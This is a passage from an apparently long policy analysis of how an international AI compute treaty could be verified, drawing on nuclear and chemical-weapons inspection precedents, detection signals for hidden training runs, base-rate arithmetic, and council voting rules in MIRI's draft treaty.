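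The Board's 2011 finding about the reactor was correct, but it didn't bring the fuel under anyone's control. A special inspection probably wouldn't have either, because the agency has to say where it wants to go, and the uranium was behind walls at a site it didn't know about. A change of government finally opened the site. The Board unanimously closed the case on 9 September 2026, nineteen years after the air strike.

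A compute treaty would face the same choice between demanding access and judging a state on the evidence already available. Relying on available evidence is quicker and avoids a refusal, but it doesn't secure chips or a trained model at a site the investigators haven't found. In the meantime, the owner could use or copy the model much more easily than Syria could have used its uranium.

### Visits that don't begin with an accusation

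Inspections happen much more often when no country has to accuse another. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections of each other's nuclear forces between 2011 and early 2020, without having to give reasons. During that time they let each other onto missile bases, but neither requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The IAEA investigates suspicious sites much more often in countries that have adopted the Additional Protocol, where doing so is politically much easier, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The agency has only ever demanded one special inspection of undeclared sites, which North Korea refused. In Iran alone, it used complementary access at three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2025). It found uranium particles at all three (Grossi, *IAEA Director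 General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

Iran held up two of the visits for months in 2020 and agreed to them only after the Board had called on it to cooperate. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol. The milder name and lower threshold probably helped the agency get in, but the agency had no way to force a government to comply once it had changed its mind.

In human rights law, states that have accepted the procedure can complain about one another to the committee that oversees the UN Convention against Torture, but none appears to have done so. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture decides for itself which prisons and police stations to visit, and has made more than 500 visits since 1990, many of them outside its regular programme. Every member expects such visits, so a government can receive one without much embarrassment. Governments can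 still obstruct visits. In 2022, for example, a UN torture-prevention body suspended its visit to Australia because officials kept it out of several places of detention. Prisons have known addresses, so this experience is more relevant to declared data centres than to hidden ones.

### Why states don't ask

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation. Russia answered both sets of formal questions under the Chemical Weapons Convention with questions of its own. It had responded similarly in the 1990s, when the United States and Britain suspected it of continuing the Soviet biological weapons programme. The three countries agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites. The visits produced evidence of past Soviet breaches, but by 1995 the arrangement had collapsed amid Russian counter-accusations and demands for equal access.

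Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States decided not to request an inspection of Iran. It had already accused Iran in public, so it faced many of the political consequences of a request anyway. An inspection would have added the risk that inspectors would find nothing. Iran could then have claimed that the OPCW had cleared it, even if the inspectors had gone to the wrong building or arrived too late.

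Uncertain intelligence makes this risk worse, as the two sets of questions to Russia suggest. Forty-five states signed the questions about Navalny, for which they had laboratory results from the OPCW. Only seven signed the ones about riot control agents, on which the OPCW had reached no conclusion. Chalmers and Wingo think the difference in evidence may explain the difference in support. The two cases also differed in other ways, including the war, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Still, if a compute treaty's supervisory body could confirm basic facts, such as a shortfall of a thousand chips, more governments might be willing to sign a request.

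Governments also want other things from the countries they suspect. In the 1990s, the United States wanted Russia's help in securing Russian nuclear weapons and may not have wanted to risk losing it in a dispute about biological weapons.

It is harder to tell whether states also protect their allies. Nearly all the public accusations described here are between adversaries, but this may be because governments keep quiet about their allies' breaches or because their allies commit fewer of them. The IAEA has investigated at least one American ally, South Korea, which failed to report some of its nuclear activities. Heinonen says the agency could have used a special inspection there. It didn't have to, because South Korea gave it access to all the sites, people and information it asked for. Libya did the same. Because both countries cooperated, it would be a mistake to count these cases as failures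 to act.

### Does a powerful friend protect a violator?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues claim that violators with a great-power patron go unchallenged, but they list no cases. Syria fits the claim well, because Russia supported Assad throughout and nobody requested an inspection.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nobody has requested a challenge inspection of any state, with or without a patron. Patrons may protect violators from such inspections, but the Convention's history can't confirm it. Confirming it would require cases in which other states challenged violators that had no patron.

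The IAEA has a mixed record of demanding special inspections in states with powerful backers. It demanded one in North Korea even though China supported the country, or was at least reluctant to see it punished. China abstained when the Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993. The agency did not demand a special inspection in Syria, but its Board found the country in breach in 2011 even though Russia and China voted against the finding. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also suspended Syria's rights under the treaty over Russian objections.

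On this evidence, patrons are better at limiting the consequences of a breach than at preventing an investigation. After the Board reported Syria in 2011, the Security Council imposed no nuclear sanctions, and Russia could have vetoed any. An automatic trigger could send inspectors to a Chinese or American data centre without anyone having to accuse a great power, but if the inspectors were turned away, governments would still have to decide how to respond.

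### Breaches that never happened

The most favourable explanation is that states seldom ask for inspections because the threat of one is enough to deter cheating. A government might decide that a secret programme isn't worth the risk if it knows other states can demand access to any building in the country. Britain's account of 2003 gives this some support. States answered its private questions knowing that formal steps could follow, and several corrected their declarations or opened a site. They may have feared a challenge inspection, or they may have made honest mistakes and been happy to fix them.

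The threat of inspection didn't deter Syria from using chemical weapons. Nobody can know how many other governments it has deterred, because a government that considers a secret programme and drops the idea has no reason to announce it. A treaty could go 29 years without a request either because every potential cheat fears inspection or because no member dares to ask for one. The deterrent effect of the IAEA's powers is just as hard to measure, since some of the countries that accepted the Additional Protocol may have given up plans that nobody else ever heard about.

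The threat of a challenge inspection probably also becomes less convincing with each year that nobody requests one, because a would-be violator has more reason to expect that the next suspicion will again lead only to questions and statements. The members of a compute treaty could avoid this by requesting a few inspections early on, over minor discrepancies in the chip register. Governments would then have some experience of making and receiving requests before the first serious accusation.

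## What outsiders can know about a training run

Seismic stations can work out where and when an underground nuclear test happened from the times its tremor reached them. Analysts may still argue about whether the tremor came from a bomb or an earthquake, but they know where to inspect.

A training run gives outsiders no such starting point. The chips draw power and give off heat for days or weeks, much as they do when they answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places such clusters between two older cases, taken from the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly hard to mistake for anything else, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large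 data centre is about as easy to see as a silo, but its use is about as hard to judge as a fermenter's.

Outsiders tend to have several weak reasons for suspicion and no strong one. For example, a building may use a lot of power, some chips may be missing from the register, and a few well-known engineers may have stopped publishing. Each has many innocent explanations, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify an inspection.

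### Power, heat and construction

AI chips use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 10,000 chips draw about 13 megawatts and 1,000 chips about 1.3. A grid company has records of customers that large, and a foreign intelligence service might obtain those records.

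Power use narrows the search much more for big clusters than for small ones. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. There are certainly more by now, but analysts could still investigate each one. Scher and Thiergart also think there were thousands or tens of thousands above one megawatt, and some factories use as much power, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would be hard to pick out by its power use alone.

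Power use is also becoming a weaker sign of a training run. According to Scher and Thiergart, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. If that continued, and algorithms also kept improving threefold each year, a run that needs 13 megawatts today would need less than 0.6 megawatts two years from now to produce an equally capable model in the same time.

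Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, which infrared satellites can sometimes detect. A data centre may stand out because its chips run day and night, so its temperature hardly changes. A heat image can suggest that a building is in use, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that outsiders are more likely to notice underwater data centres being built or serviced than operating, and that heat sensing would seldom help.

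Construction is easier to see than a training run. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power supply while they are being built, which may give other governments months of warning before the chips start running. But these photographs show only how much computing a country may soon be able to do. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. It may even be difficult to tell a data centre from another industrial building, and they think the cooling equipment may be the best clue.

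The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this physical bulk as one of the main reasons for basing verification on compute. Compute is easier to monitor than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick, but it may still be hard to monitor.

### Chips, money and staff

Sales records can show who first bought a batch of chips and how many they bought, but not where the chips are now or what they are being used for. If a company can't account for 200 chips, they may be in a secret cluster, but they may also have broken down, gone into storage or been sold on without the right paperwork.

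The records would also have to be extremely accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If sales records covered 99.9% of them, 1,500 to 2,000 chips would still be unrecorded, enough to break the MIRI draft's ban in about a week. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but nobody could confirm that from the records.

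A secret cluster also costs money, and intelligence services can look for the payments. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s would have cost about $31 million in 2025 and 10,000 about $310 million. A company might find the larger sum hard to explain to its auditors. A government with a secret military budget could easily cover either sum, so tracing payments is probably more useful against companies than against states.

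Hiring can suggest that somebody is planning a project, because specialist staff are hard to replace. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI models, chip design or chip manufacturing. If twenty of them left their jobs in the same month and moved to the same town, other governments would want to know why. But they might have joined a new company with a permitted product and a strict confidentiality policy, and hiring is very weak evidence of whether a run has started or how large it is. Tracking where scientists live and work would also be an unpleasant thing for a treaty to require.

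### Whistleblowers

An employee can report what the chips were used for, which satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues count the people whom developers publicly credited with work on well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who would know about an undeclared cluster, such as builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants.

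When many people know about a training run, even a small chance that each will talk adds up. If 500 people knew about a banned run and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. With 50 people, it would be only 22%. A run just above the limit in the MIRI draft is much smaller than those behind the latest models and would probably need far fewer staff. Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems may take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to report anything. The chances also aren't independent, since a government would choose people it trusted and they would all fear the same punishment.

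To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, where each employee would speak to them privately. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that informants wouldn't stand out. The inspectors could also show employees the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work and ask whether they are accurate. An engineer who had never heard of a secret project might still notice that the declaration credited her team with twice the computing time it had used.

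Rewards could also encourage whistleblowers. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and paid out about $600 million in 2023. Because money can also tempt people to invent accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only after inspectors had independently confirmed the claim.

A whistleblower's report is one person's account, and that person may have misunderstood the project or have a grudge against the employer. But inspectors can learn from it which building to enter, and it is particularly valuable as a second source because it doesn't depend on the same measurements as power or heat data.

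### Records that only the operator has

The operator of a data centre has much better evidence than outsiders do. Its inventory lists the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, as well as deliveries and repairs. Its job logs list which programs ran on which chips and for how long. Network records show how much data the chips exchanged, which helps to tell training from other work. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault instead of starting again.

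Checkpoints are useful because an inspector can start from one, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the company's account of that stretch is probably true. But the inspector needs the model, the data and the code, which are the company's most valuable secrets, and must run them on chips that both sides trust.

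Inspectors can run a similar test on a data centre that claims to run only finished models, by giving a model the same input again and comparing the outputs. The outputs may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles, including deliberate randomness and faulty hardware, and think fairly simple methods can deal with all of them.

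An operator could also run declared work honestly and leave other work out of the logs. Baker and colleagues would look for this with compute accounting, which compares the time the chips were active with the time the declared work should have taken. In one version of the method, the inspector calculates:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (a chip's top speed in operations per hour × the share of that speed it achieves)

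Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 H100s for thirty days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, each chip performs about 3.6 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. The operator declares 1.4 × 10^24 operations, all for answering customers' questions, which accounts for about 390,000 chip-hours. The remaining 330,000 chip-hours would allow about 1.2 × 10^24 more operations, enough for a banned run.

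The operator may be honest, though. The MIRI figures are based on chips running at half their top speed. If these chips averaged only 27% of top speed, the declared work would have taken the whole month, leaving no time unaccounted for. To reduce the risk of such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume an efficiency that operators can reach in practice and give them technical help to reach it. Under a treaty between rivals, American inspectors could end up helping a Chinese company use its chips more efficiently.

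### What the verification studies conclude

The studies suggest that outsiders would have difficulty finding hidden clusters. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't reliably get detailed knowledge of one another's computing, so checks made without the other state's cooperation are of limited use. Such checks can still reveal the broad pattern of a country's investment in chips and power.

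Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to better methods, because these sources cover too little or a determined state could evade them. They also treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement, since inspectors first need information that leads them to a site. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips. This works best for newly made chips, since governments would still have to locate the ones already sold.

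According to the studies, verification is more promising at known data centres, although their estimates of how soon it could work differ. Harack and colleagues think that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use to examine secret material. Another proposal would let rivals check what runs in a data centre, but many of its pieces still need extensive work, according to the forum post *If you can't trust, then verify*.

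AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more hopeful, and argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The disagreement is partly about how much access governments would accept, since Harack and colleagues want methods that work even at military and intelligence sites.

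Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to reduce how much inspectors would have to infer. Chips could be wired in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one efficiently across several groups. Inspectors would need to check the wiring and watch the site, but wouldn't need to see any code.

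Baker and colleagues identify six largely separate ways to verify compliance: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually make all six work. Violators could probably circumvent the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The ones that rely on people could start sooner, but their reliability is uncertain. A violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so excellent checks at declared sites do little good if hidden sites are easy to run.

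These conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, so methods that can detect those projects might miss a run only slightly over the limit. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates of what is feasible.

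Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even the most secret uses of AI. These assumptions make their optimism about known data centres more convincing.

The studies also agree partly because some of the same people wrote them. Aaron Scher worked on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, *Verification for International AI Governance* and the MIRI draft, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Harack and the Baker studies. The studies' agreement should therefore count for less than it would if they had no authors in common.

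### Twenty-one suspicious data centres

Suppose that one of 1,000 data centres hides a banned training run, and that a sign detectable from outside, perhaps an unusual pattern of power use, flags 90% of violators and 2% of innocent data centres. Analysts using this sign will probably flag the guilty data centre, but they will also flag about 20 of the 999 innocent ones. Each of the roughly 21 suspects then has about a 4% chance of being guilty.

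Even a good sign of a violation will mostly flag innocent data centres, because there are so many of them that a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are violators.

Suppose the analysts have a second, independent sign of the same quality. Both signs will flag the guilty data centre 81% of the time, and on average they will both flag 0.4 innocent ones. If both signs flag a data centre, the chance that it is guilty is therefore about 67%.

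Few governments would accuse a rival on a 4% chance. If China asked for inspections of all 21 sites, it would be wrong at least 20 times, and the council would have good reason to ask whether it was abusing its rights. A supervisory body could visit all 21, which isn't many for an organisation the size of the IAEA, and would have a 90% chance of including the guilty site. A state that waited for the second sign would usually have only one site to name, but it might wait a long time, and its chance of naming the right one would fall to 81%.

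These results assume that the signs are independent, but many aren't. A data centre that uses an unusual amount of electricity also gives off an unusual amount of heat, so a heat reading largely repeats the power reading. Suppose the second sign flags half of the innocent sites that the first one flagged, instead of 2%. Two signs then leave about 11 suspects, each with a 7.5% chance of being guilty. If the two signs always agreed, the chance would stay at 4%.

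More false alarms would do similar damage, and could occur if, for example, ordinary commercial work came to look more like training. The table shows what happens if each sign flags 10% of innocent data centres and, separately, if there are 10,000 data centres to search, which may be more realistic for clusters of about 1,000 chips.

| Invented case | Average number of suspects | Chance that a suspect is guilty |
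|---|---|---|
| One sign, 2% false alarms | 21 | 4% |
| Two independent signs, 2% false alarms each | 1.2 | 67% |
| Two signs that share half their false alarms | 11 | 7.5% |
| One sign, 10% false alarms | 101 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signs, 10% false alarms each | 11 | 7.5% |
| One sign, 2% false alarms, 10,000 data centres | 201 | 0.4% |

A supervisory body could visit 11 suspects without much trouble. With 101 or 201, inspectors would find nothing on nearly every visit, and governments would complain about the cost and the intrusion. The body would do better to ask all the suspects for records first and visit only those whose answers were unconvincing.

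The example also assumes that somebody is cheating. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that any of the 1,000 data centres hid a banned run, the chance that a data centre showing one sign was hiding one would fall from 4% to about 0.4%. Each alarm is therefore weaker evidence of cheating when a treaty deters cheating well. These estimates also cover only data centres that analysts already know about, since a cluster in an unlisted building can't become a suspect until someone adds it to their list.

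### Who should have to prove what

In most disputes, the accuser has to prove the accusation. If a compute treaty applied this rule strictly, violators would have a great advantage, because they hold the job logs and checkpoints, while the accuser has only a satellite photograph. A state could break the treaty and defend itself by saying that no one had proved a violation.

Reversing the rule completely would be just as bad. The United States could account for the chips in a listed data centre, but it could never prove that no warehouse in the country contained an illegal cluster. If the treaty required that proof, China could put it in breach of the treaty at any time by making an accusation.

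A treaty could divide the burden of proof instead. Whoever wanted an inspection would have to give a reason to inspect a particular site. The inspected state would then have to explain the evidence, produce the site's records or open the site to inspectors. The supervisory body would have to show that a breach had probably occurred before anyone punished the state, and it could count a failure to cooperate as part of the evidence.

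The standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistaken response would do. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to unclear evidence, starting with a request for clarification and a closer investigation of the suspicious site. More intrusive checks could follow, then a temporary shutdown of some or all of the state's AI clusters, and partial penalties. In the invented example, a 4% chance of guilt easily justifies asking 21 operators for their logs, but not making all 21 switch off their chips, since at least 20 innocent operators would lose business. At 67%, a short shutdown of a single site seems reasonable, but a lasting penalty doesn't.

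The burden on the state can be heavier at declared sites, where it has agreed to register its chips and report their use. It can fairly be expected to explain 330,000 missing chip-hours there. Baker and colleagues note that a closer investigation takes the operator time and money, which gives operators a reason to keep good records from the start. The treaty would have to specify which records to keep and for how long, because an honest operator might otherwise routinely delete the only evidence that could clear it.

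### Whether missing records should start an inspection

A state's refusal to hand over records that the treaty requires should probably be enough to start an inspection. Otherwise, a violator with incriminating logs would do best to withhold them and leave everyone else to argue over indirect evidence such as power bills. A refusal can itself be a breach, as it was for North Korea, and Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can also presume that it indicates a more serious one. The trigger could be automatic because it would depend only on whether the records arrived by the deadline. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a secret run or make an accusation.

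As with invitations, though, honest states may refuse in order to protect their secrets. Daley notes that someone who monitored a cluster closely could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. A rival could also demand records repeatedly until the state refused, and then get an inspection.

A short, fixed list of records would reduce both problems. The treaty could require every declared data centre to provide its chip inventory, total chip-hours and a summary of its jobs, but not its models, data or code. For more sensitive material, Baker and colleagues suggest technology that would let both sides run an agreed test on the records and see only whether the records passed. A state's refusal to provide something not on the list wouldn't automatically trigger an inspection, but the supervisory body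 could still take the refusal into account.

Operators will also lose records by accident. If 1% of the 1,000 data centres in the example did so each year, the rule would lead to about ten extra inspections a year. That seems acceptable. If operators could avoid an inspection by saying they had lost their logs, many would destroy them deliberately, and a fine would hardly deter a government that had just trained a banned model. An inspection after an accident needn't imply guilt. Inspectors would only count the chips and look at whatever evidence survived.

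This rule works much less well for hidden clusters, because nobody has to submit records for an unregistered data centre. The supervisory body could ask the government for other records, such as a warehouse's electricity bills or a shipment's customs papers. It would need to give a reason for choosing that warehouse, since an unlimited right to ask would let it look through any company's papers. If it had a reason and the government still refused, it could add the refusal to its evidence and ask to see the building.

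## Who can block an inspection, and how abuse is prevented

When a state or a supervisory body asks to inspect a building, other governments usually get a chance to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear test-ban treaty and the MIRI drafts, an executive council votes on the request. If the council can easily reject requests, a state with an unlimited right to make them might never get an inspection.

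### Voting to stop an inspection, or to start one

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it within twelve hours. Three quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. The council has 41 elected members, according to FDD (2021), an American think tank, so a suspected state needs 31 of them to object. It would have to persuade them within the twelve hours, and many delegations would probably want instructions from their capitals first.

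The test-ban treaty, by contrast, requires its council to approve an inspection. The council will have 51 members, and at least 30 must vote in favor within 96 hours of receiving the request. Otherwise the secretariat stops its preparations and the inspection does not go ahead. A member can withhold its vote for any reason, including a wish to stay out of the dispute.

FAS describes this rule as the end of a long disagreement. Some negotiators wanted a "red-light" process, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted against it in time. Others wanted a "green-light" process, in which the council had to vote in favour first, and some of them wanted a two-thirds majority. The final rule requires a vote in favour, with a threshold of 30 of the council's 51 members. That is four more than a simple majority and four fewer than the two-thirds majority that the treaty text from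 CTBTO normally requires on matters of substance.

Suppose China asks for an inspection of a building in Nevada. In a council of 51, 20 members vote for it, 15 vote against and 16 abstain. Under the test-ban rule, the request fails because it needs 30 votes in favor. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead because blocking it would take 39 votes against.

The abstentions account for the difference. If 30 members must approve an inspection, abstaining has the same effect as voting against it, and this inspection would have gone ahead had ten of the sixteen abstainers voted in favour. Abstaining helps the inspectors when 39 members must object to block an inspection. Even if all sixteen abstainers had objected, there would have been only 31 objections.

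If an inspection goes ahead unless enough governments vote to block it, bad requests can get through as well as good ones, because governments often abstain when great powers quarrel. In 2022, the UN Security Council voted on Russia's request for an investigation of Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted in favor, three members voted against, and ten abstained. Under a rule that required three-quarters of members to object and allowed no vetoes, the investigation would have gone ahead, because blocking it would have taken twelve of the fifteen votes. Some of the ten might have voted differently if they had known that abstaining would let the investigation through.

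The test-ban treaty uses both kinds of vote during an inspection. Inspectors have 60 days and must send the council a progress report within the first 25.

| Decision | Votes needed in a council of 51 | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 in favour | Helps the suspected state |
| Stop it after the progress report | 26 in favour of stopping | Helps the inspectors |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 in favour | Helps the suspected state |
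| Extend it by up to 70 days | 26 in favour | Helps the suspected state |
| Keep it going when the inspectors recommend ending it | 34 in favour of keeping it going | Ends the inspection |

A compute treaty could copy the vote on the progress report. The council might approve a short first visit fairly easily, then let the inspectors stay unless a majority voted to end the inspection. If the inspectors had already found a thousand unregistered chips, few governments would want to be seen voting to end it.

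### Whether the inspected state may vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the state that requests an inspection nor the state it suspects may take part in deciding whether to block it. Under the test-ban treaty, both may join the council's discussion "without voting". FAS says this provision is meant to let states without a council seat make their case. It doesn't discuss suspected states that have a seat, but its summary of the provision makes no exception for them.

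The effect of barring the suspect from voting depends on the voting rule. If an inspection needs 30 votes in favour, barring the suspect changes nothing, because its vote against would count the same as an abstention. If the requesting state is barred too, it needs 30 votes from other members instead of 29. If an inspection instead goes ahead unless enough members vote to block it, barring both states removes the suspect's one vote to block without disadvantaging the requesting state.

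One vote will seldom change the outcome in a large council. MIRI now proposes a small council that needs everyone's agreement, so any single member could block a decision.

### How MIRI went from a majority to consensus

The proposed treaty on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council. Under *Article III*, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects ten more countries for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote, no member has a veto, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection.

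If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies specifies in Article X that this means a majority "of the Executive Council", so eight members would have to agree. If only the members present counted, six could be enough, because the quorum is ten. A real treaty would have to settle which rule applies. Neither article stops an inspected state from voting, so China could vote against an inspection on its own territory, but to block it, China would need seven other members to withhold their support.

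The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has a council of two members, the United States and China, and requires consensus, so a proposal fails if they disagree. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps this rule and describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two countries.

Under the newer draft, China and the United States can each veto an inspection on their own territory, because neither Article III nor Article X takes away a member's vote in that case. Either can also block an inspection in a friendly country, since both must agree to any inspection. Other countries have no veto. If China and the United States agreed to inspect a warehouse in Brazil, Brazil would have to open it within 24 hours. The council could invite Brazil to join the debate but wouldn't have to.

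Vetoing an inspection in the council is also much safer for a cheating state than refusing to admit inspectors. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was itself a breach, and the IAEA's Board could act on it. Under the newer MIRI draft, a state has to grant access only after the council has called for an inspection, so a member that vetoes the inspection therefore breaks no rule. It could presumably also veto a finding that it had violated the agreement, because the draft requires consensus for all the council's "proactive" decisions.

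### Why MIRI gives the two powers so much control

Scher and colleagues explain the council's design, but not this particular vote. In the conference version, they write that decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", since no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. They also want changes to need approval from as few parties as possible, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. In their notes to Article III, they add that each power will check on the other with its own intelligence services, which should reassure both while limiting their autonomy as little as possible. They leave open who else might join the council, because they expect strong states to join the agreement only if it suits their interests.

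These are good reasons for letting the two powers control the training limits and the budget, but weaker reasons for letting each block inspections of itself. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a "critical function", and worry that without a credible threat of detection, each side will expect the other to cheat. That threat is less credible if the suspected country can veto the inspection. They also say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose voting rule is nearly the opposite.

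The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so great powers will at least sign a treaty that denies them a vote on their own inspection. But nobody has ever requested such an inspection, so their commitment is untested. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. MIRI may simply have written down what a great power would do anyway, which is refuse inspections it considers a threat.

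Adding members to the council would not help while it needs consensus, because each new member could veto inspections of itself and of anyone else. Barring the suspected state from voting would not work in a council of two either, since the accuser would then decide alone.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in the INF Treaty with quota inspections, which needed no vote. A compute treaty between two countries could do the same, at least for declared sites.

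A treaty could instead let other countries decide. Suppose the council had seven members, the United States, China and five others, and the two parties to a dispute could not vote. Three of the remaining five could then approve an inspection. No member could veto an inspection of itself, but three smaller countries could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. This is probably the best arrangement for catching a violator, but probably also the one the two powers would like least.

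### Harassment, fishing and retaliation

Governments have a legitimate reason to want some control over inspections, because a rival could abuse them. The United States might harass a Chinese company by demanding a visit every fortnight. China might request an inspection of an American data centre to learn about its military customers, with no real suspicion of an illegal training run. Either country might retaliate for one request by making three of its own.

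No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither the inspections nor the safeguards against their abuse have been tested.

Retaliation is the hardest of these to prevent, since a government can always claim that its suspicion is genuine. Retaliatory requests still have some value, because if inspectors visit a building in Nevada in March and one in Sichuan in April, both governments learn something. The greater harm occurs when a government with real evidence doesn't request an inspection because it expects a request in return. A ban on requests for some months after an inspection would prevent tit-for-tat requests, but the state that had asked for the inspection would know that it could cheat during those months without being inspected.

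### Annual caps and the argument of 1963

Both MIRI drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If each inspection disrupted a data centre for three days, that would add up to 60 days of disruption a year, which would be a minor nuisance if spread over a hundred data centres. But the drafts don't stop other states from directing all 20 inspections at the same company, or even the same building. A separate limit for each site would prevent that, but once a site had reached its limit, its owner would know that it faced no more challenge inspections that year.

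The national cap creates the same problem on a larger scale. After its twentieth inspection, a country faces no more challenge inspections that year, and a thousand H100s can exceed the training limit in about twelve days. The cap counts inspections requested by anyone, so a government friendly to the suspected state could use some of them up by requesting inspections of empty warehouses. The council could reject these requests, but under majority voting a suspected state with enough allies might get several approved.

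A cap of 20 may also be too low given the evidence inspectors are likely to have. In the earlier invented example, a single warning sign flagged 21 data centres, with a 90% chance that the guilty one was among them. If all 21 were in one country, inspectors could visit all but one and would have an 86% chance of reaching the guilty site. With 101 suspects, their chance would fall to about 18%.

The test-ban treaty instead limits inspections by not requiring any state to accept two at the same time, according to FAS. This keeps the burden down without setting a yearly quota that could run out. But a test-ban inspection can last up to 130 days with an extension. The same rule would suit a compute treaty only if its inspections were very short. Otherwise a state with two hidden clusters could finish a training run at one while inspectors were at the other.

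No formula gives the right number of annual inspections. In 1963, Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, down from twenty in 1961. Daley notes in War on the Rocks that inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage, so each government was weighing one against the other.

Calculations could have shown the two sides how likely an inspection of any one tremor was, but not how likely it needed to be. Suppose instruments had recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and inspectors had picked among them at random. With three visits a year, any one tremor would have had a 6% chance of being inspected, and with seven, a 14% chance. Sweden later argued that a 10% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, which in this example would have taken five visits. An American senator could reasonably have answered that 10% was far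 too low, and a Soviet general that even one visit was too many.

MIRI's figure of 20 is no more scientific. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full text of the book's treaty, describes its writers as "not policymakers" and asks readers to treat its numbers as guesses. The November 2025 draft keeps the cap of 20 but requires consensus to raise it, whereas the older text required only a majority of the council. If better algorithms made smaller clusters dangerous, inspectors would have more buildings to check, but either power could block an increase in the cap.

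### Evidence, costs and review

Requiring evidence is a more direct way to stop governments from requesting inspections just to look around, because they would have trouble explaining why they chose a particular building. It is hard to decide how much evidence to require. In the same invented example, requiring two independent warning signs would spare nearly all the innocent sites, but it would raise the chance of missing the guilty one from 10% to 19%.

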